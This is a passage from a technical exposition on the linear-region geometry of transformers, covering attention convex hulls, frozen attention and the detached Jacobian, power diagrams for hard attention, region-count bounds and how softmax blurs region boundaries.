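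This is plausible because each attention head computes a convex mixture and the layer adds the mixtures. But a head may not produce every vector in the hull. Fel and colleagues prove that a head can reach the whole hull if changing the query can produce every combination of differences between the scores. For n positions, the query needs at least n − 1 entries to do this. The version of DINOv2 they studied has 261 tokens per image and only 64 entries in each query, so it does not meet the condition. The head's outputs still lie in the hull, but the theorem does not guarantee that they fill it.

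Fel and colleagues call their experimental evidence preliminary. Convex mixtures of only ten landmark points per image reconstructed its tokens at least as accurately as a sparse autoencoder, a standard tool that represents activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. That comparison favours the landmarks because the researchers fitted them to each image separately, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. They also found that straight lines between two tokens' activations soon leave the area where real activations lie, while paths through intermediate data points stay close to it. They take this as support for their hypothesis, but a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The finding must therefore mean either that the data occupy only parts of the sum or that different inputs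 produce different sums.

Researchers also cannot recover the summed pieces from the activations alone. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of two triangles and also of three line segments, so someone who sees only the hexagon cannot tell which pieces made it. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

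A small transformer trained to multiply gives a cleaner example. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines heads that attend to just two digits, one from each number. If such a head always gives a share $\alpha$ of its attention to the first digit and $1-\alpha$ to the second, its output is

$$\alpha\,A_a+(1-\alpha)\,B_b,$$

where $A_a$ and $B_b$ are the vectors that the head computes from digits $a$ and $b$. With ten choices for each digit, the 100 possible outputs form a Minkowski sum of two sets of ten points. Fixing the first digit leaves ten points in the same arrangement as for any other first digit, only shifted. The geometry is this regular because the shares are constant, so the two tokens add and never multiply.

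These hulls are sets of outputs and should not be confused with activation regions, which are sets of inputs. A head with scaled scores $q$ and 0 and values 1 and 0 shows the difference. The hull of its values is the segment from 0 to 1. As a function of $q$, the output is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-q}},$$

a smooth S-shaped curve with no straight piece, so the head has no linear region in $q$ even though its hull has perfectly flat sides. The corners of the hull are value vectors, which change with the text. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* also works with a convex hull, but its corners are key vectors, and it describes which position wins the head's attention.

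The convex hull guarantee also applies only to the output of an attention layer before any further processing. *Settling* (2026), a paper on models that must avoid invalid compromises between valid answers, points out that later layers and the choice of output tokens can map convex mixtures to a nonconvex set of outputs.

### Freezing the attention patterns

Instead of leaving attention out, we can keep it and freeze its patterns, as Elhage and colleagues did in their small models. For a model with one attention layer, no MLP layer and no normalisation, the output at position $i$ is

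$$W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\,W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j.$$

Here $t_j$ is the one-hot vector for the token at position $j$, $W_E$ maps it to a residual vector, and $W_U$ maps the final residual vector to a logit for each possible next token. The matrix $W^h_{OV}$ combines the value and output matrices of head $h$. Apart from the token vectors, only the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ depend on the text, so fixing them makes the output linear in the token vectors.

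Freezing attention separates where a head attends from how an attended token changes the output through $W^h_{OV}$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head's effect is a table of 2.5 billion entries, one for each pair of an attended token and a predicted token. Elhage and colleagues searched these tables for the largest entries and found that most heads in their one-layer models copy tokens from earlier in the text.

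The separation also leads to predictable mistakes. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The current word helps determine how much the head attends to "keep", but "keep" alone determines which next words that attention makes more likely. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights.

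With two layers, the frozen equation gains terms in which one head passes on what another has moved. If the heads have patterns $A^1$ and $A^2$, the combined term moves information according to the product $A^2A^1$ and is still linear when both patterns are constants. But first-layer heads also alter the second layer's queries and keys, and so change $A^2$. Elhage and colleagues consider this probably the most radical difference between one-layer and two-layer models. Freezing the patterns keeps the $A^2$ that the first layer helped produce, but removes its dependence on the first layer.

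If we add ReLU MLP layers and freeze the norms as well, the frozen model is an ordinary ReLU network on the joint input space. Its attention layers mix positions with constant weights, which can change the orientation of the boundaries but can't make them curve, so all the earlier results about polytopes apply to the frozen model. The real model need not have the same polytopes.

In the earlier ReLU-attention example, the frozen and real neurons can disagree. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$ the attention weight is 1, so freezing it gives a neuron that is on when $x_2+x_1>1$. Both neurons are on at this input. At $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0$, the frozen neuron has a sum of 2 and is on, but the real attention weight is zero, so the real neuron has a sum of 0 and is off. If we record the attention pattern at $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$ instead, the weight is 2 and the frozen boundary becomes $x_2+2x_1=1$, so every prompt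 can give a different set of polytopes.

### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended freezing to complete modern language models, including their normalisation and gated MLP layers. The method relies on a pattern that these operations share. Each can be written as $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. Golden treats $A(x)$ as a constant and lets only the last $x$ vary:

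| Operation | Held constant | Still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the divisor | the vector being divided |
| SwiGLU, a gated MLP layer that multiplies $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ by $Zx$ | $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ | $Zx$ |
| GELU, a smooth activation function that multiplies $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 | the factor | $x$ |
| Attention | the softmax weights | the values |

The Jacobian of a model is the matrix of its derivatives, which shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Software for training networks can compute it automatically, and it also has a "detach" command that makes it treat a quantity as a constant. Golden detaches the quantities in the middle column and then computes the Jacobian. The result is the detached Jacobian, which contains one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token. If $x_i^*$ is the embedding vector of token $i$ in the given prompt, the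 model's final output vector is

$$y^*=\sum_i J_i^+\,x_i^*.$$

There is no offset because the models' linear layers have no biases. Embedding vectors in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 entries, so each $J_i^+$ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. Each matrix depends on the whole prompt, so changing one token changes the matrices for the other tokens too.

Golden applied the method to Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, at sizes up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The sum reproduced the output with a relative error of about $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic and about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised version of the work, reports errors below $10^{-13}$ in 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B. Because the error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, it comes from rounding, and the identity itself is exact.

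Golden then split each matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece maps one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called a singular value. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "first", and the strongest input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that had no clear connection to the prompt.

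A few singular values dominate each matrix. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. The stable rank of the first token's matrix averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B across 100 short phrases. Golden concludes that the models work in very low-dimensional subspaces.

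A matrix with a low stable rank can still have many pieces. One with a singular value of 10 and six singular values of 1 has seven pieces, but its stable rank is also 1.06, because (100 + 6)/100 = 1.06. The six smaller pieces can determine the output when the input lies mostly along their directions. A low stable rank also describes only the matrix for one prompt. Different prompts have different matrices, which together can use many more directions than any one of them.

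### Exact at one input

The method would reproduce any function of the form $A(x)\,x$, however curved, so its tiny reconstruction error is not strong evidence that language models are nearly linear. Take $f(x)=x\cdot x$ at $x=3$. Holding the first factor at 3 gives the frozen map $3x$, which returns exactly 9 at that point. The tangent there is $6x-9$, so the frozen map matches the function's value but not its slope.

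| Input | True value $x\cdot x$ | Frozen map $3x$ | Tangent $6x-9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 15 |

At 3.1, the frozen map is off by 0.31 and the tangent by 0.01. The frozen map has half the correct slope because it lets one factor change and holds the other fixed. For small steps its error is proportional to the step, so even close to 3 it is not a good approximation of how the function changes.

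Golden also reports that the ordinary Jacobian fails to reproduce the model's output. This is true of the paper's calculation, which multiplies the Jacobian by the input without adding the tangent's offset. In the example, this gives 6 × 3 = 18 instead of 9. With its offset of −9, the tangent is exact at 3 and much more accurate than the frozen map nearby. The failure therefore shows that the model lacks the special form in which the offset is zero, but not that the detached Jacobian is a better local approximation.

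For any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the rank-one matrix $yx^T/(x^Tx)$ maps $x$ exactly to $y$. The detached Jacobian's exactness at one input therefore doesn't show whether its entries are informative about the model's computation. They may be, because the detached Jacobian is built from the model's own weights and recorded values.

In a ReLU network, by contrast, freezing the on/off states at one input gives the affine map that the network applies throughout the polytope, and the frozen and ordinary Jacobians are the same. Freezing one factor of $x\cdot x$ gives $3x$ at 3 and $3.1x$ at 3.1, so no two inputs share a map. The detached Jacobian of a transformer also changes from input to input, so it doesn't identify a region. In the revised version, Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear and says explicitly that they are not piecewise linear. He warns in both versions that the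 matrices become very different a short distance away.

Golden argues in defence that points near a token's embedding don't matter much, because real inputs are always tokens from a fixed vocabulary. This is a fair reply to worries about tiny changes to an embedding. But questions about a prompt usually involve replacing one word with another, which is a large change, and the frozen map is less reliable for large changes than for small ones.

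A linear map meant to work for many inputs has some error at each of them. In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) replaced some attention layers with linear maps to make models run faster. They fitted each map to minimise the average squared error over data, and derived an upper bound on the error to help choose which layers to replace. Because these maps apply across inputs, they are closer in purpose to a linear region than a map that is exact for one prompt.

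### What frozen maps are good for

Frozen maps are most useful for dividing an existing output among the input tokens. Because the detached Jacobian has no offset, the tokens' contributions $J_i^+x_i^*$ add up to the output exactly. In the example, the frozen map assigns $3\times3=9$ to the input, which is the whole output, while the ordinary slope times the input gives 18. *HiLRP* (2026) uses the same idea to explain the decisions of vision transformers. The method passes a score from the output back to the image, and treats normalisers and gates as constants so that none of the score is lost or created at these steps. It also classes the products of queries with keys, and of attention weights with values, as operations in which both factors vary.

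Frozen maps also let researchers trace connections inside a model. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) replaced MLP layers with transcoders, which are sparse and more interpretable substitutes, found the important connections for a given input, then interpreted the relevant attention scores separately. Ameisen and colleagues used the same combination of transcoders and frozen attention to build their graphs of feature interactions. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the strength of a connection is the source feature's output vector times a frozen Jacobian times the target feature's input vector. The Jacobian treats attention, normalisation and MLP nonlinearities as constants fixed by the prompt, so the strength describes how a signal travels between the two features for that prompt.

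Golden also tried using the detached Jacobian to steer models. The method computes the matrix at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixes the result into the model's activations. When given a sentence about visiting Arizona to continue, Llama 3.1 8B described hiking the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Golden sees the success as evidence that the matrices capture meaning, but the evidence is thin, with one example for each of three models. If a single piece dominates the matrix, almost every input is sent in the same output direction, and the method would work much like the older technique of adding a fixed vector to the activations.

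The main weakness of frozen attention is that it takes the attention pattern as given. In the head with scores $q$ and 0 and values 1 and 0, the query affects the output only through the attention weights. The output rises from 0.73 at $q=1$ to 0.88 at $q=2$, but the map frozen at $q=1$ stays at 0.73, so the query appears to have no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspected the same kind of omission in their acronym example, where "National" appeared to have almost no effect.

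The attention pattern may not be a unique explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods for assigning credit to inputs, notes that different attention patterns can lead to the same or nearly the same prediction. In the simplest case, where two positions have identical value vectors, weights of 0.73 and 0.27 give the same output as weights of 0.5 each, but the frozen map divides the credit differently. The model did compute the recorded pattern, so the division correctly describes that run, but this doesn't show that the prediction depended on the pattern.

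Several researchers have therefore started to analyse the attention patterns themselves. Lee and colleagues observe that the field lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents one such tool. It divides each attention score into contributions from different parts of the model, then raises all scores gradually from zero to their real values and adds up each contribution's effect on one attention weight. For example, if two positions have scaled scores of 1 and 0, the weight on the first rises from 0.5 to 0.73, so the effects must add up to 0.23. A contribution that raises every score by the same amount has no effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The calculation uses 64 small steps to account for the softmax's nonlinearity instead of freezing the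 softmax.

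## How many regions can hard attention create in a fixed context?

Freezing an attention pattern leaves out how the head selects where to attend. Hard attention includes this selection, with the head copying only the value of the highest-scoring position. If the keys stay fixed and only one position's query changes, the boundaries between regions are flat, and the regions can be counted. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* counts them for a whole stack of transformer blocks.

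### One head and its keys

Let $q$ be the query and $k_1,\dots,k_N$ the keys. Position $j$ wins if no other key has a larger dot product with $q$. Expanding a squared distance shows what the winning regions look like:

$$\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2-\lVert k_j\rVert^2=\lVert q\rVert^2-2\,q\cdot k_j.$$

The term $\lVert q\rVert^2$ is the same for every key, so the key with the highest score also has the smallest left-hand side. Geometers call the left-hand side the power distance from $q$ to a site $k_j$ with weight $\lVert k_j\rVert^2$, and the resulting partition a power diagram. In a Voronoi diagram, each point belongs to its nearest site, so the boundaries run halfway between sites. Giving a site a larger weight in a power diagram moves the boundary away from that site and enlarges its cell.

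With these weights, every boundary passes through the origin, where all scores are zero. The cells are therefore cones with their tips at the origin. Doubling a query doubles all its scores and doesn't change which one is highest.

Take the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and write the query as $(q_1,q_2)$. The scores are $q_1$, $q_2$ and $-q_1-q_2$. Three rays from the origin, in the directions (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−2, 1), separate the three cells. Now add a fourth key at (0.1, 0) and try the query (0.2, 0):

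| Key | Score | Distance from the query | Power distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.36 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.2 | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 |

Hard attention selects (1, 0), even though the fourth key is by far the nearest to the query. It never selects the fourth key for any query. That key lies inside the triangle of the other three, at 0.4 times the first plus 0.3 times each of the others, so its score is always the same weighted average of their scores and cannot exceed the largest of them. The number of cells is therefore the number of corners of the keys' convex hull, which is at most $N$.

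A short key can lose for every query, but only if other keys surround it. For keys with 64 entries in general position, enclosing one takes at least 65 others, so in a context of up to 65 tokens every key wins for some query. If all keys have the same length, the weights are equal and the power diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram. Every distinct key is then a corner of the hull, however many keys there are.

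Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) described the same picture earlier in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation*. In their construction, a linear layer before the attention head places the coefficients of chosen affine functions in the keys. The head selects the function that is largest at the query and returns the value assigned to that function. The functions have offsets, so the cells need not be cones. They prove that, with enough cells, one softmax head and such a linear layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain. The designer chooses the keys in this construction, but a language model computes them from the text.

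### The jump at a boundary

Inside a cell, the head's output is constant because the head always copies the same value vector. The residual connection adds this constant to the moving vector $x$, so the attention layer computes $x$ plus an offset. Each cell has its own offset, and the output jumps at the boundary between cells. For example, if the key (1, 0) has the value 3 and the key (0, 1) has the value 0, the head outputs 3 for the query (1, 0.99) and 0 for the query (0.99, 1).

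*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* defines linear regions only for continuous functions, so the jump is awkward for it. The paper introduces "log-lifted" values to get a continuous limit. Each value $v_j$ becomes $e^{\tilde v_j/\tau}$, where $\tilde v_j$ is a fixed number and $\tau$ is the softmax temperature. As $\tau$ falls to zero, $\tau$ times the logarithm of the head's output tends to

$$\max_j\,(q\cdot k_j+\tilde v_j)-\max_l\,(q\cdot k_l).$$

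Suppose the query is a single number $q$, with keys 1 and 0 and lifted values 0 and 1. The limit is $\max(q,1)-\max(q,0)$, which is 1 for negative $q$, falls linearly to 0 as $q$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 0. This function is continuous, with bends at $q=0$, where the winner changes, and at $q=1$, where the bend comes from the values and the winner stays the same.

The device does not describe a real model as its temperature falls, because a trained model's values are fixed. In this example, the second value is about 22,000 at $\tau=0.1$ and keeps growing as $\tau$ shrinks. The paper points out that if the values are fixed and positive, the same logarithmic limit is zero everywhere. Negative values have no logarithm, so the limit cannot be applied to them.

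The region counts do not need the device. The paper describes its transformer blocks as continuous, but its proofs of the counts use ordinary fixed values, which make the blocks discontinuous. The proofs count sets on which the network applies one affine map, and these sets are well defined whether or not the network is continuous.

### Several heads

Each head has its own query matrix, so we first put all the heads' cells in the space of the residual vector $x$. If head $h$ computes its query as $W_Q^{(h)}x$, its score for position $j$ is $x\cdot a^{(h)}_j$, where $a^{(h)}_j$ is that position's key in head $h$ multiplied by the transpose of $W_Q^{(h)}$. A joint cell is a set of vectors $x$ over which each head's highest-scoring position is constant.

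Tropical algebra turns the count of joint cells into a count of corners. It is ordinary algebra with addition replaced by taking the maximum and multiplication replaced by addition. In this arithmetic, a head's highest score, $\max_j x\cdot a^{(h)}_j$, is a polynomial with one term per key. The convex hull of the keys is its Newton polytope, and each corner of the hull corresponds to a cell. Multiplying the heads' polynomials means adding their highest scores:

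$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_j\; x\cdot a^{(h)}_j=\max_{j_1,\dots,j_H}\;x\cdot\big(a^{(1)}_{j_1}+\dots+a^{(H)}_{j_H}\big).$$

The right-hand side is again a maximum of linear functions, one for each way of choosing a key in every head. Its Newton polytope is the Minkowski sum of the heads' hulls, and the corners of that sum correspond to the joint cells. The model never computes the sum of highest scores, which is only a tool for counting the cells.

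For example, let the first head have the three keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and let the second have their negatives. Each head has three cells, which would allow nine pairs of selected positions. Only six occur, because the sum of the two triangles of keys is a hexagon, which has six corners. The missing pairs are those in which both heads select the same position, because the first head selects the position where the original key scores highest and the second selects the one where it scores lowest.

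For $H$ heads, $N$ keys and residual vectors with $d$ entries, *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* proves that the number of joint cells is at most

$$N^H\ \text{ if } H<d,\qquad C\,(HN)^{d-1}\ \text{ if } H\ge d,$$

where $C$ depends only on $d$. The paper illustrates the first case with $d=512$ and 512 keys. A single head has at most 512 cells, while eight heads can have up to $512^8$, about $4.7\times10^{21}$, with the same number of attention parameters.

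An exact maximum already existed under another name. A maxout unit is a neuron that outputs the largest of several affine functions of its input, so a head's highest score is a maxout unit without biases. Montúfar, Ren and Zhang (2021), in *Sharp bounds for the number of regions of maxout networks*, proved that a layer of such units has at most this many regions, and that some weights reach the maximum:

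$$\binom{H-1}{d-1}+\sum_{j=0}^{d-1}\binom{H}{j}(N-1)^j.$$

With two heads, three keys and two dimensions, the formula gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, as in the hexagon example. With three heads, six keys each and three dimensions, the maximum is 92, so an illustration of this case in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* is mistaken in giving the Minkowski sum $6^3=216$ corners.

For units with biases, the maximum that Montúfar and colleagues found would be 216. A bias on the queries can affect attention similarly, because the boundaries of different heads no longer have to meet at one point. The largest possible exponent then rises from $d-1$ to $d$. This hardly affects language models, which have far fewer heads than dimensions, so their bound is $N^H$.

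### Why orderings are the wrong thing to count

Hard attention depends only on which score is highest. Applying the standard formula for counting regions to the hyperplanes where pairs of scores tie therefore gives too high a count, because those hyperplanes separate queries whenever the full ranking of the scores differs, even if the same position scores highest.

With three keys in the plane, the tie lines are three complete lines through the origin that form six sectors, one per ranking. Only half of each line separates different winners. On the other half, the two keys tie for second place, so crossing it does not change the head's output. Ten keys in the plane can have 45 tie lines and 90 rankings, but at most ten winners. With enough dimensions, all 3,628,800 rankings of ten keys can occur, still with ten winners. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* calls the surplus of rankings over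 winners a "ghost-region overcount" and avoids it by counting the cells of the power diagram directly.

Earlier bounds for maxout networks had the same flaw. They extended each tie into a complete hyperplane, which gave a bound of order $(mk^2)^n$ for $m$ units that each compare $k$ functions of $n$ inputs. Montúfar and colleagues found that the exact maximum, in the case with biases, is of order $(mk)^n$ when there are at least as many units as inputs.

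### Stacking blocks

The upper bound for a deep model follows the same reasoning as for ReLU networks. Inside a joint cell, the attention layer adds a constant to $x$, so the MLP's flat boundaries stay flat in terms of $x$. By the formula for hyperplanes in general position, an MLP with $m$ ReLU neurons can cut each joint cell into at most $B=\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$ pieces. If $V$ is the largest number of joint cells in any block, one block has at most $VB$ regions. For example, two joint cells, two neurons and two dimensions give at most 2 × 4 = 8 regions.

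Each region of the first block is convex, and the block maps it affinely into the second block's input space. The region's image meets each of the second block's regions in at most one convex piece, so the two blocks together have at most $(VB)^2$ regions, and $L$ blocks have at most $(VB)^L$. If only the context length grows, $B$ is constant, and the bound is of order $N^{HL}$ when $H<d$ and $N^{(d-1)L}$ otherwise.

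The proof assumes that no region of the earlier blocks collapses onto a later boundary. Without this "noncollapse" assumption, two keys could tie for every input in a region, leaving hard attention no unique key to select. The assumption is mild because a block's map inside a region is $x$ plus an affine MLP term. This map is invertible unless the MLP weights cancel the residual connection in some direction, and an invertible map cannot collapse a region onto a hyperplane.

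To show that the exponent cannot be improved, the paper constructs a transformer that reaches it. Like the construction for deep ReLU networks, it relies on folding. It uses one entry $y$ of the residual vector and a second entry $z$, the anchor, which stays close to ½. The head's query is $(y,z)$, and its keys are $(p_j,\,-\tfrac12p_j^2)$, with $p_j=(j-\tfrac12)/N$. The scores are

$$y\,p_j-\tfrac12 z\,p_j^2=\frac z2\left[\left(\frac yz\right)^2-\left(\frac yz-p_j\right)^2\right].$$

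Hard attention selects the key whose $p_j$ is closest to $y/z$. The anchor is necessary because the cells are cones, so their boundaries pass through the origin. Such boundaries can divide up the ratio of $y$ to another entry, but not $y$ by itself.

With $N=4$, the numbers $p_j$ are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Start with $y=0.182$ and $z=0.5$. The ratio $y/z$ is 0.364, so attention selects the second key. Its value is $\tfrac12(1-0.375)=0.3125$, which raises $y$ to 0.4945. Each key's value shifts a small interval of $y$ inside that key's cell onto the same interval around ½. The MLP then stretches this interval by a factor of $8N=32$ to fill the range from 0 to 1, which takes 0.4945 to 0.324. In the next block the ratio is 0.648, so attention selects the third key.

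Four small intervals of $y$ now each cover the full range after one block. Each contains four smaller intervals that do so after two blocks, which makes 16, and after $L$ blocks there are $4^L$. Up to $\min(H,d-1)$ heads can do this in parallel, each with its own entry of the vector and all with the same anchor. The number of regions is then at least $N^{\min(H,d-1)L}$. Since the upper bound grows at the same rate, the maximum is

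$$\Theta\!\left(N^{\min(H,\,d-1)\,L}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the count grows like this power of $N$, up to a constant factor, while $H$, $d$, $L$ and the MLP width stay fixed.

The MLP in this construction uses two neurons per active entry, and together they act as a linear map, so attention creates all the boundaries between regions. The network multiplies its input by the same matrix on every counted interval, and only the offset changes.

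### Worst cases and real models

These numbers are the region counts that some choice of weights and keys could produce. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* contains no experiments, and its conclusion lists the effect of training as an open question. Hanin and Rolnick found that ReLU networks have far fewer regions than the maximum, both with random weights and after training. There is no obvious reason to expect attention to come closer to its maximum.

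The folding construction would also fail in ordinary computer arithmetic. For a context of 512 tokens, each block's MLP stretches its input by a factor of 4,096. After three blocks, the intervals are about $1.5\times10^{-11}$ wide, but neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 0.25 are about $3\times10^{-8}$ apart, so most of the intervals contain no representable number.

Real text can reach far fewer regions than the bound allows. If the context is fixed and only the last token changes, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 possible inputs, which fall into at most 50,000 regions. The bound for 32 heads, 32 blocks and 100 keys is $100^{1024}$, or $10^{2048}$, even without counting MLP neurons. Nearly all of those regions would contain no real prompt. They could still matter to a researcher who changes activations directly, as in steering experiments, because those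 changes can be of any size.

The exponent also leaves out the constant $B$, because it describes only how the number of regions grows with $N$. For $d=512$ and an MLP with 2,048 neurons, $B$ has about 500 digits, while $512^8$ has 22. In the worst case, the MLP therefore divides the space far more finely than attention does, and attention's contribution stands out only because it grows with the length of the text.

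The count also leaves out normalisation, unless the analyst holds the divisors fixed, and it replaces softmax with hard attention. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* shows that softmax comes close to the hard output only at some distance from the boundaries.

### When is the context really fixed?

The power diagram describes one query moving among constant keys. It does not describe the joint input space, and *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* notes that combining one fixed set of cells per position does not describe that space either. The result's usefulness depends on whether a researcher can change one vector without changing the keys.

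Cross-attention, which Liu and colleagues also analyse, meets the condition exactly because its queries come from one sequence and its keys and values from another. For instance, a translation model can attend from the translation it is writing to the source text. Changing a vector on the translation side does not change any of the source keys.

In a language model with a causal mask, the condition almost holds for the last position. Earlier positions cannot attend to it, so changing its vector does not change their residual vectors, keys or values in any block. The exception is the last position's own key, which changes with its query. Fixed-context analysis is therefore a reasonable way to study how the last position selects among earlier tokens.

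Letting the last position attend to itself can change the regions a lot. Suppose a head's queries and keys both equal the residual vector, and three earlier positions have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). As in the earlier circle example, a key $k_j$ scores higher than the last position's own key, which scores $\lVert x\rVert^2$, only inside a circle. Here the circle's diameter runs from the origin to $k_j$. The three infinite cones shrink to pieces inside three circles, and the last position attends to itself everywhere outside them. At $x=(0.2,0)$, the key (1, 0) still scores highest, with 0.2 against 0.04 for the position's own key. At $x=(2,1)$, the key (1, 0) scores highest among the earlier keys, with 2, but the position's own key scores 5.

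The region where a position attends to itself is neither flat-sided nor convex, but the head still computes one affine map there because it copies a value that is linear in $x$. In deeper blocks, the boundaries remain at worst quadratic as long as attention is hard and there is no normalisation, because each block's input is affine in $x$ within a region and its scores multiply at most two such functions. With a different query-key matrix, a position might never attend to itself, and the power diagram would then be exact. A researcher can test this for a given prompt by comparing the position's score with itself to its highest score with an earlier position. If the gap is wide, the flat description holds for small changes to $x$.

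When a token in the middle of a prompt changes, its own output behaves as it would at the last position, because it also attends only to earlier tokens. But later positions read its key and value, which changes their own vectors, so the keys available to the final position vary from the second block on. In models without a causal mask, such as most vision transformers, every other position can attend to the changed token, so the keys are constant only in the first block.

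### Counting the functions a transformer can imitate

A softmax transformer generally has no linear regions to count, even in a fixed context. Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, therefore count the regions of the piecewise linear functions that an architecture can approximate. In their definition, an architecture realises at least $R$ regions if it can approximate some continuous piecewise linear function with $R$ regions, as accurately as desired, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The definition allows all tokens to vary.

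Their first theorem concerns a maxout layer that takes a whole sequence of $T$ tokens as input. Each unit outputs the maximum of at most $T$ affine functions. Three transformer blocks with hard attention reproduce such a layer exactly on a bounded set of inputs. With softmax instead of hard attention, multiplying the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ of order $1/\epsilon$ keeps the error below any chosen $\epsilon$.

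The construction first shifts each token's entries into a separate range, so that the shared MLP can apply a different linear map at each position. One attention layer averages the results across positions with equal weights, which yields the affine functions. Another attention layer takes their maximum by using the same numbers as scores and values, so a head that copies the value at the highest-scoring position outputs the highest score.

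This also removes the jump, because two positions with equal scores now have equal values, so the output stays continuous when the selected position changes. Softmax can therefore approximate the output well even at the boundary. For two scores, the softmax average is never more than about $0.28/\lambda$ below the maximum.

The hard-attention network has flat-sided regions even though all tokens vary, because none of its scores multiplies two varying vectors. In the layer that takes the maximum, queries depend only on position, so each score multiplies a constant query by a varying key. In the averaging layer, neither queries nor keys depend on the content of the tokens. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* also keeps its scores linear, but with constant keys and a varying query. Neither count therefore measures what products of two varying vectors add.

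A second theorem covers every continuous piecewise linear function. If it has at most $R$ regions and each of the $T$ tokens has $n$ entries, then

$$3\left\lceil\frac{R^{\,2nT+1}-1}{T-1}\right\rceil$$

blocks are enough. The proof writes the function as the difference of two convex functions, each a maximum of affine functions. The guarantee is very expensive. For two tokens of one number each, a function with ten regions gets 299,997 blocks. That many blocks suffice, but the theorem does not show that they are necessary.

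The third theorem gives the region count. For an architecture with $D\ge3$ blocks and $m$ output entries per token, the number of regions is at least

$$\left[\frac{mT}{g}(T-1)+1\right]^{g(\lfloor D/3\rfloor-1)}\;\sum_{j=0}^{g}\binom{mT}{j}(T-1)^j.$$

$g$ can be any whole number up to the smaller of $nT$ and $mT/2$ for which $mT/g$ is even. The formula comes from the lower bound that Montúfar and colleagues proved for deep maxout networks, with three transformer blocks replacing each maxout layer. For four tokens with one input and one output entry each, and $g=2$, the theorem gives 67 regions for three blocks, 3,283 for six and 160,867 for nine. This case uses 20 heads per block, residual vectors with 31 entries and MLPs with 140 neurons.

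Both counts grow exponentially with depth, but they are not comparable. The power-diagram count has upper and lower bounds and refers to the regions of an actual hard-attention network as one vector moves. The count by Gu and colleagues has only a lower bound and describes how flexible an architecture is across all possible weights. Unlike the power-diagram count, it applies to softmax, but it assigns no regions to any particular softmax model. It therefore can't be used to check whether two prompts lie in the same region of a trained model.

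## What do softmax, smooth activations and normalisation do to region boundaries?

Fixing the context removes the products between tokens, but a real transformer still isn't piecewise linear in the one vector that varies. Softmax blurs the boundaries of hard attention without moving them, and smooth activation functions blur a neuron's boundary in the same way. Gated MLP layers make the map quadratic within each region, and normalisation can bend the boundaries.

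### Softmax keeps the winner

The temperature $\tau$ of a softmax is the number that divides the scores before exponentiation. If the scores are raw dot products, standard attention has $\tau=\sqrt{d_k}$. The temperature affects how much weight the highest-scoring position gets, but not the order of the weights. As *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* points out, the highest-scoring position and the boundaries where two positions tie are therefore the same at every temperature, so the power diagram of hard attention also shows which position gets the most weight in a softmax head.

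The output inside a cell is still not affine on any patch of queries, unless it is the same for every query. The output is an analytic function of the query, so if it matched an affine function on a small patch, it would match that function everywhere. But the output is bounded, because it stays inside the convex hull of the values, and an affine function bounded on the whole space is constant.

How far is the softmax output $A(q)$ from the winner's value $v_i$, which hard attention would copy? Suppose the winner's score beats every other score by at least a margin $\delta$. Each other position then gets at most $e^{-\delta/\tau}$ times the winner's weight. There are $N-1$ other positions, and moving all the weight to one of them would shift the output by at most $D$, the largest distance between $v_i$ and another value. This gives the bound in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*:

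$$\lVert A(q)-v_i\rVert\;\le\;D\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau}.$$

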